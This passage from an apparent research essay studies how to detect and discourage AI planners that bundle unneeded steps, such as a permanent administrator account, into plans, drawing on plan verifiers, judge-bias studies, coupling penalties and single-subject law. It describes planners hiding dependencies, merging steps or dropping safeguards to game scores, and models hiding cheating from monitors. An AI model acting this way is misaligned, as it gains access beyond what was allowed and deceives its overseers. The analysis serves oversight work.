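Feedback from a failed attempt may not correct a model's mistakes either. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, found that a small model left out some of the materials needed to make items in the game and invented others. It often repeated the errors even after it was given feedback that its plan had failed. So whenever their agent made a new item, the researchers' software replaced the model's list of requirements with the materials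 the game had actually used, rather than relying on the model to correct itself.

### Graph-based plan verifiers

Several 2026 projects check or improve plans by treating them as graphs, with steps as points and dependencies as links. They mostly look for missing or incorrect links, but the hospital wants to find unnecessary ones.

Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GNNVerifier*, argue that fluent descriptions can mislead a language model that checks a plan. Their verifier is a neural network that works on the graph. It scores the plan as a whole and estimates the risk that each step uses the wrong tool or that each link is unreliable. One of the things it considers is how much of what a later step needs comes from the earlier one:

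compatibility = needed inputs that the earlier step produces / all inputs the later step needs

Suppose that step 4 needs a locked database and a key, and step 5 produces an account and a key. The compatibility is 1/2, so step 4's dependence on step 5 looks reasonable. If step 4 needs only the database, the compatibility is 0 and the false claim of dependence is easy to spot, provided that the planner has listed the inputs honestly.

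To train the verifier, Hao and colleagues damaged correct plans by substituting wrong tools and by removing or merging steps. A high risk on a link therefore mainly suggests that something is missing between two steps. A language model then repairs the plan, but it may only replace a tool or insert a step, so it can't delete step 5 as the hospital wants.

The verifier improved plans. On one set of tasks about combining AI models, the share of GPT-4o's plans that exactly matched a reference plan rose from 34.2% to 43.8%. Another measure, link F1, gives a plan partial credit for matching some of the reference plan's dependencies. In *Topology-Consistent Task Planning over Cellular Workflow Complexes for LLM-Based Agents*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) report a link F1 of 66% on multimedia tasks with a small language model, up from about 20% with an earlier graph-based method. They caution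 that a plan can have the structural consistency their method looks for and still be wrong. *DisasterBench* (2026) uses a stricter measure, under which a plan passes only if its dependencies match the reference at every step.

All these measures need a reference plan, which the hospital doesn't have. They also don't test whether a dependency is necessary. An unnecessary dependency lowers the score if the reference lacks it, but so does a sensible design that differs from the reference. If the reference contains the unnecessary dependency, a planner gets a higher score for copying it.

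### How many flags are right?

Because most dependencies in a plan are probably genuine, even a good auditor can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that a plan has 40 stated dependencies and 4 are false. The auditor flags 80% of the false ones and 10% of the genuine ones. On average, it raises

4 × 0.8 + 36 × 0.1 = 3.2 + 3.6 = 6.8 flags

Only 3.2 of these, or 47%, are right, and the auditor misses 0.8 of the false dependencies. The table compares this auditor with two worse ones.

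| Share of false ties flagged | Share of genuine ties flagged | Total flags | Flags that are right | False ties missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 6.8 | 47% | 0.8 |
| 80% | 30% | 14.0 | 23% | 0.8 |
| 20% | 10% | 4.4 | 18% | 3.2 |

The second auditor has about the same false-alarm rate as DeepSeek-V3.1 in the mathematics test. The third is about as poor at recognising independence as GPT-4o was in CaT-Bench. This third auditor raises the fewest flags, which could make the plan look safer even though the auditor has missed most of the false ties.

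The audit also changes how much harm the hospital would accept because of a dependency. Before the audit, each dependency has a 90% chance of being real, so with the earlier values of *W* = 100 and *B* = 0, the hospital would accept up to 90 of harm. If the first auditor flags the dependency, the chance that it is real falls to 53%, and the limit falls to 53. If the auditor doesn't flag it, the limit rises to about 98, so the hospital would accept slightly more harm for a false dependency that the auditor misses than it would have before the audit.

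### What to do with a flag

Since more than half of the first auditor's flags are wrong, the hospital shouldn't remove a step just because the auditor flagged a tie. It should first check the flagged ties that make unwanted steps hard to remove. A false tie between copying the records and checking them would matter much less, because the hospital wants both steps.

The IT department can check whether what step 5 supposedly passes to step 4 already exists. If it does, engineers can run a deletion test before the hospital removes step 5. If the plan breaks during the test, either the auditor was wrong or the dependency has another cause that the planner didn't name.

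A second auditor can help decide which flags to test first. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, a dependency that both flagged would have an 88% chance of being false. The real figure would probably be lower because models share errors.

If a step could do serious harm, the lack of a flag shouldn't be enough reason to accept the dependency. Because a permanent administrator account is at stake, the hospital should test the dependency even if the auditor has confirmed it.

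### Can the planner's explanation mislead the auditor?

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as judges of answers to questions about images. The models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when they saw only the answer, but 29.7% when they also saw an ordinary justification for it. Deliberately persuasive arguments lowered the rejection rate by about the same amount. An honest planner with a mistaken explanation might therefore mislead an auditor as much as one that was trying to.

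The explanations made the models more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, without clearly changing how well they could tell the two apart. Generic text that gave no reasons did not have this effect. Models that had called an answer "definitely incorrect" still accepted it 36% to 39% of the time after seeing a plausible explanation.

Two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although Luna was more easily misled on a second set of questions. Warning the models, or having them answer the question themselves first, gave limited or inconsistent protection. Withholding the explanation is more reliable because it then can't influence the auditor.

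But the argument may contain facts that the auditor needs. The hospital can record the auditor's first answer, then share the facts that the hospital has confirmed, as it would with an alternative planner. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) similarly argues for checking what an explanation asserts, because the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

### Does an auditor favour its own model family?

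Many models, though not all, favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. To separate favouritism from quality, they compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average.

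The judges didn't know who had written the answers, and naming the models slightly reduced the bias. Hiding the planner's identity is therefore a weak remedy. Awuni and colleagues found that models also gave extra support to answers from other models in their family. Much of this extra support correlated with how predictable the wording was to the judge. Rewriting every dependency in the same plain format might therefore help, but nobody appears to have tested this on plans.

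Clear criteria don't remove the bias either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models whether code would pass certain tests, so a computer could check their answers. GPT-5 was 97% accurate overall, but it was about 20 times as likely to say that a failed test had been passed when the code was its own as when the code came from an unrelated model. Most of the other models showed a much smaller bias or none.

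In a separate test of instruction following, using a panel of five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Asking about one criterion at a time led to slightly more self-preference than asking about all of them together. This is a drawback of auditing dependencies one by one, so it is especially important that the auditor and the planner are different models.

Other studies found less favouritism. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) measured 20 models and found that 8 favoured their own text, 9 were biased against it and 3 were close to neutral. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong sign that its judges favoured models from their own families.

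The hospital can measure whether its auditor misses more false dependencies when they come from a model in the auditor's own family. Half of the planted false dependencies could come from a model in that family and half from an unrelated model. If the auditor caught 90% of the unrelated model's false dependencies but only 60% of those from its own family, the hospital should use a different auditor for plans from that family.

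### Ties that a correct audit will confirm

The locked database example would pass an audit that checked each dependency separately, even if the audit made no mistakes, because step 5 does have to happen before step 4. Interleaved steps would also pass.

A milestone such as "environment ready" can hide a false dependency between two steps, because the links to and from the milestone are true by definition. The auditor should also check steps 4 and 5 directly, without the milestone, and state what, if anything, one supplies to the other.

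When the auditor confirms a dependency, it can also report whether anything else could supply the same thing. If it lists another source, the hospital has a specific alternative to try when it replans.

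## Should unnecessary coupling be penalised?

The checks described so far look for unnecessary ties in a finished plan. Developers or reviewers could also discourage such ties by taking points off any plan that is more tightly coupled than its task requires. Nobody appears to have tried this on AI-written plans. Related evidence comes from AI systems trained with other imperfect rewards, and from American states, most of which have a stricter rule that each law may cover only one subject.

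### Three ways to measure coupling

The simplest measure is the number of dependencies. The original hospital plan has two, because the check needs the copy and the switch needs the new database. The locked database adds a third, because the switch also needs the key from step 5.

Another measure is how much of the plan the hospital loses, on average, when it strikes one step. This adapts "propagation cost", a measure of software structure from *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2006). As *How maintainable is the Firefox codebase?* explains, propagation cost is roughly the share of a program's files that a change to one randomly chosen file may affect, directly or indirectly. For a plan, the hospital can strike each step in turn and count the steps that no longer work, including the struck one.

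| Step struck | Steps lost in the separable plan | Steps lost with the locked database |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy the records | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| 2. Build the new database | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
| 3. Check the copy | 3 | 3 |
| 4. Switch patients over | 4 | 4 |
| 5. Create the account | 5 | 4, 5 |
| **Average share of the plan lost** | **7/25 = 28%** | **8/25 = 32%** |

The average rises by only 4 percentage points, although striking the account now costs the hospital the whole switch.

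Neither measure shows whether a tie is necessary. If the new software really accepted the switch only from the planner's account, the plan would still have three dependencies and an average loss of 32%. If the account were separate again, but the software would not switch patients until the copy had passed its check, the plan would have three dependencies and an average loss of 36%. It would look more coupled than the locked database even though it would be safer.

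Excess coupling deals with this by comparing each plan with the least coupled plan of similar quality, judged as before by its goal, cost, time and risk:

excess coupling = coupling of the plan − coupling of the least coupled plan of similar quality

| Version of the plan | Dependencies | Average share lost | Share lost in the least coupled similar plan | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable | 2 | 28% | 28% | 0 |
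| Locked database | 3 | 32% | 28% | 4 points |
| Software accepts only the planner's account | 3 | 32% | 32% | 0 |
| Switch waits for the check | 3 | 36% | 36% | 0 |

In the last row, the plan without the safeguard does not count as similar because it is riskier.

The comparison makes sense only if designs for the same job can have different amounts of coupling, as they can in software. MacCormack and colleagues found that a deliberate redesign of the Mozilla web browser made it significantly more modular than before, and more modular than the Linux operating system, which had initially been the more modular of the two.

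### The penalty and its weight

The penalised score of a plan is

*S* = *Q* − *kE*

where *Q* is the plan's score on everything else, *E* is its excess coupling in percentage points and *k* is the weight of the penalty.

In the earlier training example, plans without the account earned 0.9 points on average. Plans with the account tied to the switch earned 1.2 if training also gave one point for each account that the hospital granted. The locked database has an excess of 4, so the penalty makes the tied plans less rewarding than plans without the account only if 4*k* is more than 0.3, which means a weight *k* above 0.075. A weight of 0.05 is too low, because the tied plans still earn 1.0 and training still favours them.

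The developers probably don't know how much their training rewards the account. If the reward were three points instead of one, *k* would have to be above 0.375.

They could set *k* very high to be safe, but this creates the opposite problem. At *k* = 1, a good plan with one harmless shortcut could lose 4 points, when approval is worth only 1. A useless plan with no ties would score 0, so training would push the planner towards the useless plan.

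The penalty is also a crude proxy for the harm the hospital cares about. Tying the switch to a printed newsletter could add as much excess coupling as tying it to a permanent administrator account. Lagerström, MacCormack and colleagues (2019), in *A Methodology for Operationalizing Enterprise IT Architecture and Evaluating Enterprise IT Modifiability*, found that tightly coupled applications cost significantly more to change. That is some reason to discourage even harmless ties, but it would justify only a small penalty.

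### Choosing a plan or training the planner

To calculate excess coupling exactly, the hospital needs the least coupled plan of similar quality, perhaps from an alternative planner. Once it has that plan, it can use it. The penalty is therefore most useful for choosing between plans when the hospital has to estimate how coupled that plan would be, for instance from similar jobs at other hospitals. A wrong estimate may lead to a bad choice, but it doesn't change how the planner writes its next plan.

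Developers could instead use the penalty in training. They would give the planner practice jobs for which engineers already knew a loosely coupled plan, and hope that it learned to write looser plans for new jobs too. This could help many hospitals at once. But training would reward the planner equally for loosening its plans and for just making them look looser.

Experiments with other penalties suggest that this is a serious risk. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained a coding model with a penalty for signs of cheating in its written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing it in the reasoning. The coding agent Composer also avoided a penalty without writing better code, by learning to ask questions instead of making risky edits.

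Choosing between plans can cause a milder version of the same problem. If the hospital picks the best-scoring plan out of thousands, that plan is more likely to have coupling that the measure missed.

### How a plan can score well and stay coupled

The easiest way to lower a score based on stated dependencies is to leave some out. The planner could keep the locked database but not mention that the switch needs the key. The plan would then appear to have no excess coupling. The hospital would be worse off than if the planner had stated the dependency, because it might strike the account and discover the problem halfway through the move. Measuring coupling with deletion tests would prevent this where the hospital can run them safely.

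The planner can also lower the average share lost by changing how it divides the work into steps. If it adds five trivial steps to the locked-database plan, such as ordering posters and booking a meeting room, and nothing depends on them, the average falls from 32% to 13%, but the account is as hard to remove as before. Even adding the account as a separate step lowers the average, from 37.5% for the four wanted steps alone to 28% for the original five-step plan.

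Counting dependencies avoids the padding problem, but a planner can lower the count by merging steps. If it merges the account into step 2, the plan has only two dependencies, the same number as the separable version, and the hospital can no longer strike the account. Reviewers would therefore have to compare plans that are broken into the same steps.

A planner might also drop useful safeguards. If the hospital's quality rating leaves out the risk of switching patients to bad records, the plan without the safeguard counts as similar in quality. Making the switch wait for the check then adds 8 points of excess coupling, twice as much as the locked database, so training would push the planner to remove the safeguard first.

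Finally, the baseline may be wrong. If nobody finds the plan in which the IT department holds the key, the locked database will be scored as having no excess coupling. If the baseline plan has a hidden flaw, such as needing staff who aren't on duty, the planner will be penalised for coupling that was necessary. The planner shouldn't supply the baseline, since it could make its other plans look good by choosing a heavily coupled one.

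Side-effect penalties have run into similar trouble. They reduce an AI agent's reward according to how much it changes its surroundings compared with some baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, showed that the choice of baseline can itself cause bad behaviour. In one simulated task, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, the vase broke in the baseline, so the agent could collect the reward and then reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent could have a reason to prevent changes it hadn't caused, such as a person eating food from the belt.

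### When coupling is useful

A safety check should usually be tied to the risky step it guards, as when the switch waits for the copy to pass its check. The hospital can still skip the check, but only by deliberately changing the safeguard.

Ties can also help people with different priorities to agree. Gilbert, in *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process*, gives an example with three legislators and three policies. The numbers show how much each legislator gains or loses:

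| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator 1 | +20 | −2 | −3 | +15 |
| Legislator 2 | −3 | +20 | −2 | +15 |
| Legislator 3 | −2 | −3 | +20 | +15 |

Each policy would lose two to one on its own, but all three legislators would vote for the package. If a rule prohibited linking the policies, none of them would pass.

Logrolling of this kind can also hurt people left out of the trade. In another of Gilbert's examples, two legislators gain 35 between them by passing A and B together, while the third loses 50.

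Gilbert distinguishes logrolling from riders, which are unpopular provisions attached to popular bills. Suppose seven members of a legislature each gain 5 from one policy and lose 4 from another. Three committee members like both policies and control which bills reach a vote. If the committee members combine the two, the other seven will accept the package for a gain of 1 each, although they would have preferred the first policy alone and get nothing in return for accepting the second.

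To tell riders from real trades, Gilbert would ask whether each part of a bill would pass in a separate vote if legislators kept their promises to each other. Part of a real trade would pass because its supporters had won the extra votes with concessions, but a rider would fail.

The administrator account is a rider by this test, because the hospital would reject it on its own and gets nothing for accepting it. If a supplier offered cheaper support in return for the account, the hospital could have a reason to accept both. The supplier would have to state the offer openly so the hospital could judge whether the saving was worth the risk.

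Briffault (2019), in *The Single-Subject Rule*, doubts that courts can apply this distinction reliably. A bill's supporters may not know whether they already have a majority, so they may accept an extra provision to win a few more votes. It is then hard to tell whether they made a trade or let in a rider. A hospital can tell more easily, because it can ask its own departments what they want and why.

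### Laws with only one subject

Instead of penalising coupling, a hospital could require each plan to cover only one subject. According to Briffault, 43 American state constitutions contain some version of this rule for legislation. Eighteen of the 24 states that let citizens propose laws by petition apply it to those proposals too. The rule's main purposes are to prevent logrolling and riders and to make laws easier to understand.

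Unlike a fixed rule, a penalty can let a plan through if its benefits outweigh a little unnecessary coupling. In *Climate Solutions v. State of Washington* (2026), the Washington Supreme Court applied the rule that an initiative may cover only one subject. The case concerned an initiative that voters had approved in 2024 to protect access to natural gas. It required some utilities and local governments to provide gas, but it also limited building codes and the powers of air pollution agencies. The court held that the initiative broke the rule and that the offending provisions could not be separated from the rest, so it struck down the whole initiative.

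The greatest difficulty is the lack of a reliable definition of "subject". Marshfield (2026), in *Against the Single-Subject Rule for the Citizen Initiative*, explains that any two provisions share a subject under a broad enough description, and that almost any provision contains several under a narrow enough one. Florida's supreme court once rejected an initiative that gave patients a free choice of healthcare provider and barred limits on that choice "by law or contract", because it counted limits in law and limits in contracts as two subjects.

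At the other extreme, Minnesota legislators put agriculture, broadband and housing in one bill titled "An act relating to state government", according to the Minnesota House of Representatives. Likewise, a hospital planner could put the administrator account under "moving appointments to a new system", while a very strict reviewer could call copying and checking separate subjects.

This vagueness gives judges a lot of discretion. Marshfield describes a 2010 study in which John Matsusaka and Richard Hasen examined more than 700 votes by appeal judges in over 150 cases. Where courts enforced the rule aggressively, the best predictor of a judge's vote was how much the judge agreed politically with the initiative.

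The rule still has some meaning, however. In *Does Law Matter?*, Gilbert used surveys to estimate how many subjects each ballot proposition contained. Judges were 78 percentage points more likely to find a violation in the proposition with the highest count than in the one with the lowest. Judges' ideology also mattered, especially when the law was unclear.

There is little evidence that strict enforcement does any good, and Marshfield knows of no study that found benefits. There is also no good evidence of the harm the rule is meant to prevent. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *What's Next for the Single Subject Rule?* (2011), Hasen and Matsusaka wrote that they knew of no empirical study showing that initiatives with several subjects had harmed the public.

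Strict enforcement doesn't seem to have changed how Oklahoma's legislature drafts bills. Briffault counts at least eleven violations found by the state's supreme court since the early 1990s, and the judges complained that they were tired of repeating the warning. The Federalist Society's *Citing Rule Against Log-Rolling, Oklahoma Supreme Court Overturns Comprehensive State Tort Reform* reports that a dissenting judge warned that such strictness could threaten long but coherent laws, including the 368-section Uniform Commercial Code.

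Legislators may also bundle bills because they are short of time. In 2023 opponents of two controversial proposals in Nebraska delayed other business with a long filibuster. CSG Midwest's *In the Midwest, every state constitution has a single subject rule* (2024) describes how legislators responded by packing provisions from different bills into larger ones. A planner that may submit only a limited number of plans could have a similarly innocent reason to bundle steps.

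A provision that was improperly bundled into a bill can also stand if legislators later amend it. In 2019 Ohio legislators put two limits on contacting crime and accident victims into a budget bill, then amended both in later bills. Court News Ohio's *Revised Laws on Soliciting Crime and Accident Victims Properly Enacted* (2026) reports the state supreme court's ruling that the amendments had cured any violation of the rule against such bundling. A hospital should therefore not treat its approval of a small change to an administrator account as approval of the account itself.

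One advantage of excess coupling over "subject" is that someone can show a tie is unnecessary by producing a working plan without it. But "similar quality" is vague too. In the earlier costing example, the plan without the account cost about 14% more, so the tie is excess if the hospital accepts plans costing 15% more as similar, but not if its limit is 10%. If the limit were published, a dishonest planner would know how expensive to make the alternative look. The Washington court feared this kind of evasion when it refused to define manipulation precisely.

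### Requiring a reason for each tie

A milder option is to let the planner keep any tie it can justify. The planner would name what passes between the steps, as in a dependency audit, and also state the downsides of avoiding the tie. The safety check would be easy to justify, but for the locked database the planner would have to explain why the IT department can't hold the key.

This preserves useful coupling and doesn't require the hospital to choose a weight. But a long plan could contain hundreds of ties, and reviewers who had to read a reason for each might soon stop paying attention. Marshfield proposes that courts be lenient with general policies and stricter with provisions that benefit particular people or places, which were the main problem when states first adopted the single-subject rule. Similarly, the hospital could demand detailed reasons only for ties to steps that give the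 planner or another outsider something lasting, such as access, money or control.

Marshfield also suggests that courts divide an initiative into separate ballot questions instead of striking it down. If the planner can't justify tying steps together, the hospital could likewise ask for a version that separates them rather than reject the whole project.

The planner may still give a false reason or fail to mention a tie, so dangerous steps still need testing. If a test reveals an important tie that the plan left out, the hospital should examine the rest of the plan more closely. Developers should be careful about training the planner on whether reviewers accept its reasons, because that would reward convincing reasons whether or not they were true.
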